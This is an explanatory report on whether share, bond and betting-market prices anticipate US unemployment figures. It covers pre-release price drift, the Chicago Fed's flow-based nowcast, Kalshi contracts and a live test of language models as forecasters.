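If some traders know or can predict a figure, prices should start moving in the right direction before it comes out. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, looked for such movements before 30 regular US releases, using second-by-second prices of futures on the S&P 500 and on ten-year government bonds from January 2008 to March 2014. They measured each surprise as the difference between the published figure and the Bloomberg consensus forecast. To compare releases, they divided each surprise by the standard deviation of the surprises for that release.

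Twenty of the 30 releases moved prices significantly, and in nine of those the prices began to drift in the right direction about half an hour early. On average, the drift made up about 40 percent of the total movement. The nine were:

- two surveys of purchasing managers
- existing and pending home sales
- consumer confidence
- retail sales
- the first two GDP estimates
- initial jobless claims

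The table gives the price change, in percent, for a surprise of one standard deviation. "Before" covers the half hour before the release, and "total" also includes the five minutes after it.

| Release | Shares, before | Shares, total | Bonds, before | Bonds, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 0.001 | 0.435 | −0.005 | −0.283 |
| ADP private payrolls | 0.005 | 0.159 | −0.003 | −0.099 |
| Initial jobless claims | −0.005 | −0.096 | 0.008 | 0.052 |
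| Services purchasing managers | 0.104 | 0.167 | −0.044 | −0.090 |
| Pending home sales | 0.099 | 0.147 | −0.028 | −0.053 |

The payroll report moved prices more than any other release, but prices showed no drift before it. Given the standard error of 0.013 on the first figure in the table, at most about 6 percent of the share-price reaction could have come early. Before jobless claims, only the bond market drifted, with 16 percent of its movement coming ahead of the release.

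The unemployment rate is not among the 30 releases, but the Bureau publishes it in the same report as payrolls, so the payroll results are close but indirect evidence. Kurov and colleagues describe two earlier studies of the employment report, with conflicting results. Hautsch, Hess and Veredas (2011), who included the unemployment rate itself, found that German bond futures moved in the right direction in the last minute before the US figures between 1995 and 2005. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) found no such movement in US share-index futures before payrolls between 1997 and 2013.

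This kind of evidence sets an upper limit on how much of the news is already in prices. For payrolls, the limit in the last half hour before the release is close to zero. But the forecasts in the consensus are on average five days old, and prices may have absorbed news between then and the last half hour. An event study provides no way to extract that news, because the researcher calculates the surprise from the published figure, which a nowcaster does not have, and share prices before the release also reflect company profits, interest rates and everything else investors care about. Kurov and colleagues show that an early signal can move prices as much as the official release does, even when it is only half as precise, so a 40 percent drift does not mean that traders knew 40 percent of the figure.

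### Leaks or better forecasts

Prices could move before a release because traders have seen a leaked figure or because they have forecast it better than the consensus. Kurov and colleagues found some support for the leak explanation. Five of the seven market-moving releases from bodies not bound by the federal security rules for economic statistics showed drift, compared with four of the other thirteen. Drift was also stronger when an organisation sent its figures to journalists in advance and only asked them to keep the figures confidential. However, the two surveys of purchasing managers showed strong drift even though their publisher, the Institute for Supply Management, gave journalists no advance copy.

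The evidence for better forecasting is also mixed. The median forecast of Bloomberg's top-ranked economists helped predict the surprise in nine of the 20 releases, but not in payrolls. It beat the consensus significantly in five, and only one of those, existing home sales, showed drift. Price data that a private firm collected from online shops helped predict surprises in consumer price inflation, yet inflation releases showed no drift either. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a different study, which concluded that careful analysis of public information can produce an advantage without any leak.

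A change in British rules provides a cleaner test. Until July 2017, ministers and other officials received many official statistics a day early, and around 50 people saw the GDP figures in advance in the final years. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compares the pound's movements before and after this access ended. Before the change, the pound drifted ahead of the releases of consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales, in the direction the figures would later push it. This drift made up about 42 percent of the total movement. Afterwards the drift weakened and the pound moved more at the moment of release. The statistics and the forecasters' methods did not change at the same time, so leaks are the most likely explanation for the earlier drift. The study left out the British unemployment rate because the government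 publishes it alongside benefit claims, for which Bloomberg's forecasts were missing after January 2017.

In the United States, the Labor Department stopped giving reporters early access in May 2020, but the president still receives the jobs figures in advance. On 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart of employment growth at 8:20 p.m., twelve hours before the December report came out. CBS News (2026) reports that its totals matched the published ones, and Fortune (2026) reports that federal policy bars officials from commenting until 30 minutes after a release. The chart did not show the unemployment rate, but anyone who recognised the new employment data could have traded on them overnight. A researcher testing whether prices anticipate the report should leave that month out, because any early price movement could have come from the chart.

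### Trading on a forecast from Google searches

If a forecaster can predict the unemployment rate before share prices reflect it, a trading rule based on the forecast should make money. Bock tested this in *Quantifying macroeconomic expectations in stock markets using Google Trends*, using the forecasts from search data described earlier. The rule, applied once a month, 15 trading days before each release, was to buy the S&P 500 if unemployment was likely to fall, or to rise by less than in the previous month. If a faster rise was likely, the rule was to bet against the index. Each position was held until the next month's decision.

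From March 2007 to December 2017, the rule returned 445 percent when its forecasts used Google searches for "laid off" and 211 percent when they used only past unemployment rates. Holding the index throughout returned 92 percent. The 211 percent return suggests that much of the gain did not come from the search data. All versions of the rule avoided the large losses of the financial crisis, when unemployment rose for many months in a row and past rates were enough to predict further rises.

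Bock ignored trading costs because the rule needs at most 24 transactions a year. At 0.1 percent each, about 260 transactions would reduce the 445 percent return to roughly 320 percent, so costs would not eliminate the profit. The choice of search term matters more. Bock highlighted "laid off" because it gave the most accurate forecasts over the same years in which the rule traded, but a trader in 2007 could not have known that it would. The category "jobs" returned about 108 percentage points less than the univariate version.

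Bock also ran the rule on 544 variations of the forecasting models and found that those with smaller forecast errors tended to earn more. The correlation was −0.15, so forecast accuracy accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in how the variations ranked. The variations share most of their data, so the relation is less certain than its p-value (below 0.01) suggests.

The trading rule treats falling unemployment as good for shares, while the event studies find that in expansions shares tend to fall on such news. Both can be right, because the rule holds its position for a month and the reaction to the release is only a small part of that month's return. If the rule's profit is real, the share index three weeks before a release did not yet reflect everything that past unemployment and public search data implied about the economy. That would be a reason to use unemployment forecasts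 to predict share prices, and to be cautious about using share prices to predict unemployment.

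## Unemployment nowcasts and betting markets in regular use

Forecasters make almost no direct use of share and commodity prices in the unemployment estimates they now publish regularly. Zhao and colleagues compared their language models with nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks. Only the Chicago Fed's nowcast covers unemployment, and it uses benefit claims, job postings, internet searches and surveys. People can now also bet on the unemployment figure itself, and the prices of those bets have been about as accurate as the consensus forecast.

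### From job flows to an implied rate

The Chicago Fed described the first version of its model, the Chicago Fed Unemployment Rate Nowcast (CHURN), in June 2025. It later expanded the model into the Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators, which Brave and colleagues described in April 2026. Both versions estimate how fast people enter and leave unemployment, because the balance between these flows determines where the unemployment rate is heading.

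The job-finding rate $f$ measures how fast people leave unemployment:

$$f = -\ln\frac{U_t - U_t^{s}}{U_{t-1}},$$

where $U_t$ is the number of unemployed people this month and $U_t^{s}$ is the number who have been unemployed for less than five weeks. Despite its name, the rate also counts people who stop looking for work. The job-separation rate $s$ measures how fast employed people lose or leave their jobs, and is the value that solves

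$$u_t = e^{-(s+f)}\,u_{t-1} + \left(1 - e^{-(s+f)}\right)\frac{s}{s+f},$$

where $u$ is the unemployment rate. The fraction $s/(s+f)$ is the implied rate, at which unemployment would settle if both flows stayed as they are.

Suppose 7.0 million people were unemployed last month and 7.1 million are this month, 2.3 million of them for less than five weeks. The other 4.8 million were already unemployed last month, so $f = -\ln(4.8/7.0) = 0.377$. With a labour force of 170 million, the unemployment rate has risen from 4.12 to 4.18 percent, which requires an $s$ of about 0.017. The implied rate is then

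$$\frac{0.017}{0.377 + 0.017} \approx 4.3\%.$$

Each month the actual rate moves about a third of the way toward the implied rate, so it would rise by about 0.04 percentage points next month. If job finding fell by 5 percent, the implied rate would rise to about 4.5 percent.

A forecaster cannot do this calculation before the release, because the counts come from the same household survey as the unemployment rate. The Chicago Fed therefore estimates $f$ and $s$ from data published earlier.

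### The thirteen inputs

CHURN used ten inputs, and the 2026 version uses thirteen:

- new claims for unemployment benefit, and the share of insured workers drawing it
- the previous month's official hiring and layoff rates
- job postings on Indeed and from the data firm Lightcast, each divided by private payroll employment
- Google searches related to unemployment
- three weekly indexes from the polling firm Morning Consult, covering unemployment, lost pay and job search
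- a Conference Board survey question on whether jobs are plentiful or hard to get
- a New York Fed survey of how likely people think they are to find or lose a job
- the Bloomberg consensus for the coming unemployment rate

For weekly and daily series, Brave and colleagues use the value from the reference week, so that the inputs cover the same days as the survey.

They condense the thirteen series with partial least squares, which forms weighted averages called factors. The weights are set so that the factors move as closely as possible with the job-finding and job-separation rates. Two factors capture about 90 percent of the variation in the inputs and about 70 percent of the variation in the two rates. Adding more factors barely improves the fit to the rates. The dominant inputs are new claims, the share of insured workers on benefit, Google searches and the Conference Board question.

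The last step converts the implied rate into a forecast:

$$\Delta \hat{u}_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta u^*_t,$$

where $\Delta u^*_t$ is the change in the implied rate since the previous reference week. The model adds the predicted change to the last published unemployment rate. The estimation starts from the assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to zero, which would make the forecast identical to the no-change benchmark, and moves away from it only as far as the data justify. In CHURN, the starting assumption was that the implied rate explains just 1.5 percent of the variation in monthly changes, according to the Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025).

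### Why the model has no share or commodity prices

Neither account of the Chicago Fed's model discusses share or commodity prices, so there is no evidence that its builders tested and rejected them. Unemployment depends on job finding and job separation, so the builders looked for series that track those two flows and checked that each new private series moved closely with established measures of them, such as benefit claims. A share index measures neither flow. Even the extra series that Brave and colleagues use to fill in late hiring and layoff figures, such as announced job cuts and small firms' reports of hiring, describe employment directly.

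Working with flows also shows why unemployment is changing. Between January 2023 and March 2026, slower job finding accounted for almost 80 percent of the rise in the implied rate, and more separations accounted for only about 20 percent. New benefit claims stayed low throughout, so a forecaster who watched only claims would have seen little reason for unemployment to rise.

Share prices may still affect the model through the consensus. Bloomberg's contributors include traders and portfolio managers, according to Zhao and colleagues, and their forecasts can reflect what they infer from markets. The model would then include whatever price information professional forecasters consider useful, although nobody can separate it from the other information in their forecasts.

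### How accurate the nowcast has been

The table shows errors in percentage points for the months from January 2018 to March 2026, leaving out the last quarter of 2025.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed, revised data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Chicago Fed, data as first published | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Chicago Fed, revised data, without the consensus | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| The same, also without claims and official hiring and layoff rates | 0.27 | 0.98 |
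| Consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| No-change benchmark | 0.30 | 1.13 |

The Chicago Fed's nowcast was significantly more accurate than both the economists' consensus forecast and the no-change benchmark. It also beat the consensus when it did not use the consensus as an input. Without benefit claims and the official hiring and layoff rates, it did worse than the consensus. That last comparison puts the private data at a slight disadvantage, because most of those series began only in late 2020 or early 2021, after the largest movements in unemployment.

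Brave and colleagues do not report average errors excluding the pandemic, but they compare the forecasts over moving 24-month windows. The nowcast was better by a statistically significant margin for just under two years of the pandemic period, but not in more normal times.

Almost all of the consensus forecast's squared error in the Chicago Fed's test comes from before 2022, and most of it presumably from the pandemic in 2020. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) puts the consensus's RMSE at 0.132 points for releases since 2022. At that accuracy, its squared errors over all 96 months of the test would have added up to about 1.7, but they added up to about 50. Its RMSE since 2022 is about equal to the error floor of 0.13, which leaves very little room for any other forecast to do better.

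The test also makes the nowcast look somewhat better than it is. CHURN had an average absolute error of 0.20 points from January 2018 to April 2025, compared with 0.24 for the consensus and 0.31 for the no-change benchmark. The 2026 version is much more accurate, but its test covers the same 88 months and eight more, so its builders already knew how CHURN had done on nearly all of the data. The builders also scored every forecast against the unemployment rates as of April 2026. Economists in the Bloomberg survey try to predict the first published figure, so later revisions count against them.

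In normal times, the nowcast is more useful for its timing. The Chicago Fed publishes a first estimate seven to ten days before the release and a final one a day or two before, while Bloomberg collects the consensus forecasts in the final week. CHURN could also produce an estimate every week. The Chicago Fed highlights three months in which CHURN differed markedly from the consensus: May 2022, January 2023 and December 2023. The published rate was closer to CHURN in two of them, which is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to show an advantage.

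### Job-loss posts as an early sign of claims

The nowcast depends heavily on claims, so an earlier estimate of claims could make it available sooner. In *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the weekly number of new benefit claims, rather than the unemployment rate, from Twitter posts. They trained a language model on 8,838 labelled posts to recognise people saying that they had lost their job, applied it to posts by 31.5 million American users, and reweighted the results by age, gender and location to match the population.

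Lee and colleagues estimated their forecasting equation on data from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2022. Over the two weeks before each claims release, adding the posts lowered the RMSE by an average of 54.3 percent from that of a model using only past claims and the consensus forecast for claims. In the week ending 21 March 2020, new claims jumped to 2.9 million. Two days before that week ended, the model with posts predicted 2.66 million, and the model without them predicted 327,200.

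The most striking result again comes from the pandemic, although Lee and colleagues report that the posts improved the forecasts in each of the three years. For the unemployment rate, the posts would mainly help forecasters make their estimates earlier. The government publishes claims for the reference week on the following Thursday, about two weeks before the unemployment rate, so by the day before the release a forecaster already has the actual claims. Twitter has also restricted access to its data since 2023, which makes the method hard to use today.

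### Betting on the figure itself

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, has offered contracts on the monthly unemployment rate since July 2021. A typical contract pays $1 if the published rate is above a stated level and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.62 for "above 4.0 percent" implies a probability of about 62 percent. The difference in price between neighbouring contracts gives a probability for each possible figure.

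Suppose the contracts for "above 3.9", "above 4.0", "above 4.1" and "above 4.2" cost $0.90, $0.62, $0.22 and $0.05.

| Published rate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% or lower | 1 − 0.90 | 10% |
| 4.0% | 0.90 − 0.62 | 28% |
| 4.1% | 0.62 − 0.22 | 40% |
| 4.2% | 0.22 − 0.05 | 17% |
| 4.3% or higher | 0.05 | 5% |

The most likely figure is 4.1 percent. The average is 4.08 percent if the lowest and highest groups are counted as 3.9 and 4.3 percent. Polymarket, a rival platform, sells a separate contract for each range of values, so each price can be read directly as a probability.

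These contracts are a much more direct signal than a share index, whose link to unemployment shifts over time and with the business cycle. An unemployment contract's payout depends only on the next published figure, including its sampling noise and rounding, and turning its price into a forecast requires no estimated coefficient. According to Diercks and colleagues, no other liquid financial market prices unemployment.

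Prices still differ from true probabilities in some ways. Traders may pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, as people do for insurance, and this would make high unemployment look more likely than it is. Diercks and colleagues find some evidence of this, since unemployment came in at the low end of the range a little more often than prices implied. Buyers on Kalshi also tend to overpay for cheap contracts, which exaggerates the chance of extreme figures.

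Some contracts trade rarely, so their last price may be out of date. In March 2026, Kalshi showed $392,404 of trading in its market on how high unemployment would go that year, but only $8,711 in its market on a single week's jobless claims.

On release day, the market has been about as accurate as the consensus. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, that Diercks and colleagues report for unemployment releases since 2022.

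| Forecast | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.109 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi, average of the distribution | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| Kalshi, median | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi, most likely figure | 0.107 | 0.135 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Over roughly 45 releases, the gap between 0.109 and 0.107 amounts to one extra miss of a tenth of a point. For headline consumer price inflation, Kalshi's median had a lower average absolute error than the consensus (0.063 against 0.081 points), but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

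This is also indirect evidence about share and commodity prices. Kalshi's traders have money at stake and can see those prices up to the last minute, along with the consensus. If recent price movements contained much information about the coming figure that the consensus lacked, the contracts should have been more accurate than the consensus. They could still have a small advantage, since 45 releases are too few to detect one.

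*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) studies Kalshi's contracts on 44 unemployment releases, at seven points from 30 days to one hour before each release. It tests forecast accuracy only for inflation. For unemployment, it tests whether a surprise in one release changes what traders expect from the next, and finds no significant effect.

In Angelini's data, the standard deviation of the market's distribution was typically 0.12 points, close to forecasters' actual RMSE of 0.13, so traders seem to judge their uncertainty about right. The market's average forecast was 3.869 percent, compared with 3.900 for the consensus, but part or all of that gap may come from the calculation. For inflation, Angelini assigns each outcome the midpoint between two thresholds, so a value above 3.9 but not above 4.0 would count as 3.95. Published unemployment rates have only one decimal place,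 so the value could only be 4.0. If Angelini used the same rule for unemployment, with thresholds a tenth of a point apart, it would lower the market's average by about 0.05 points, which is more than the gap.

Kalshi's own accuracy claims are less informative. According to Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, the company's researchers calculated a Brier score of 0.02 for its markets just before they closed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The 0.02 covers many kinds of event, some nearly certain by the time trading ends. In the example above, the four contracts would score about 0.14 on average even if every probability were exactly right, because nobody knows the unemployment rate to the tenth of a point the day before the Bureau publishes it.

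### Language models as monthly forecasters

Zhao and colleagues ran a live test comparing four language models with the consensus, the Chicago Fed and betting prices. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 and 80 billion parameters. They instructed each model to search for official releases, the consensus, news and market movements.

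Across all sixteen indicators, GPT-5 had the best score, +0.004, where zero equals the consensus. That is a statistical tie with the consensus. The other three models scored modestly below it. All except the smaller Qwen3 model did better than a univariate model.

The only result for unemployment alone comes from simulated betting. Each hour before the release, the simulation bet $1 on the Polymarket range that contained a model's latest nowcast. If that range cost $0.25, the dollar bought four contracts, which paid $4 if the official rate fell in the range and nothing if it didn't. In the test on the February and March 2026 figures, betting on the best language model's nowcasts had a higher return than betting on the Chicago Fed's.

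That is weak evidence that the language model was more accurate, because all the bets, which numbered in the hundreds or more, depended on just two published figures. The method also magnifies tiny differences between forecasts. Forecasts of 4.04 and 4.06 percent round to 4.0 and 4.1, so the two forecasters bet on different outcomes, and one can win everything while the other loses everything.

The researchers' follow-up in July and August 2026 again used Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests do not show whether the much stronger models released since then can beat the consensus on unemployment. The same error floor would limit those models and all other forecasters.
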